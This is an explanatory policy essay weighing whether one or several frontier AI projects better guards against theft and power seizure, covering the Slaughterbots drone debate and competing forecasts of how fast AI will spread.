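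Whether one AI project is safer than several depends partly on how bad a seizure of power would be compared with a theft. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of letting terrorists steal a dangerous model. The risk of a theft is then 2% with one project and almost 10% with five. Suppose also that each project's leader has a 5% chance of trying to seize power, and that nobody can stop him if his is the only project. If there are five projects, each of the other four has an independent 50% chance of stopping him, so an attempt succeeds only about 6% of the time. The total risk of a successful seizure falls from 5% to about 1.6%. With these invented numbers, five projects are better only if a seizure would be more than about twice as bad as a theft. People who expect an AI dictatorship to be permanent will probably prefer several projects, while those who mainly fear an engineered pandemic may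 prefer one.

Access to AI can be wide and still have limits. Hendrycks and colleagues propose spreading technologies that favour defence and restricting those that make catastrophic attacks much easier. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and making AI systems refuse dangerous requests. A company can also let millions of people use a model through its own servers without giving them a copy. This limits misuse, but users depend on a supplier that can cut them off, as Ukraine depends on Starlink.

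### Cheap drones in many hands

The 2017 film *Slaughterbots* depicts what might happen if small armed drones spread widely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI and other technologies. In the film, a salesman presents palm-sized drones that recognise a person's face and kill with a small explosive charge. He claims a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists.

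Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, replied that armies could jam or shoot down small drones and that even chicken wire could stop them. He also doubted that a treaty would prevent terrorists from making crude versions. Russell and three co-authors answered that autonomous weapons could still become weapons of mass destruction, because a few people could launch as many as they could afford. A Swiss government test in 2018 supported one detail of the film. Researchers fired a three-gram explosive charge at a model head and concluded that a person would be very unlikely to survive.

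*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines an even larger attack and claims that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit into a single large aircraft hangar. A footnote gives each drone's dimensions as 4 × 4 × 2 centimetres but its volume as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. The claim is still roughly right with the correct volume, since about 8.2 billion drones would take up 262,000 cubic metres and the hangar in the example holds about 260,000. Delivering the drones would be harder than storing them, because a battery that small could not carry a drone far and someone would have to bring each one close to its victim.

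The war in Ukraine has given both sides of the argument some support. Cheap drones kill many people, but nets and jamming stop some of them, and most still need a pilot. Cities have far fewer defences than a front line. Central control of frontier AI would do little to stop an attack like the one in the film, because face recognition can run on a small, cheap computer. Controls on explosives and on bulk sales of drones would probably help more.

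The attackers in *Slaughterbots* can kill their opponents, but the film does not show them governing anyone. If many people had such drones, politics could become more violent without a small group taking charge. The drones could still contribute indirectly to a coup if frightened citizens accepted emergency powers and a much larger robot police force in return for protection.

### Would AI spread fast enough to give anyone sudden dominance?

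Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe separate delays in inventing an AI method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a capable AI system has little power unless people give it access to money, machines or important decisions.

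*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes nearly the opposite forecast. It estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about 1,000 times as much research effort, then raises this to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment. Even its cautious projection has AI research capability growing ten-billion-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers. The forecast depends heavily on the tenfold allowance for physical limits, which may be too small if new weapons need years of tests, factories and trained users, however good the research.

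The evidence on adoption is mixed. Ukraine's ground-robot missions roughly quadrupled between January and October 2026, which suggests that an army at war can adopt machines much faster than an ordinary business. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. An AI developer can also avoid some of the usual delays by using its own models, as Anthropic does in its research. But the humanoid trials fit the sceptical view better because weak batteries and fragile joints have kept the robots from doing much useful work.

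Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers. They argue that this would concentrate power and make society depend on a few companies whose failure could affect everyone. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse, for example by improving cybersecurity. Their approach makes sense if dangerous capabilities spread slowly enough for defenders to adapt. It is riskier for biological weapons, because one successful attack could kill millions before anyone could respond.

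Slow adoption would make a sudden seizure of power less likely, because courts, legislatures and rival companies would have years to react. It would do less to prevent a gradual one. A government could replace its tax inspectors with machines in one decade and its riot police in the next, making a reasonable budget argument each time, and never face a crisis that leads to mass protests.
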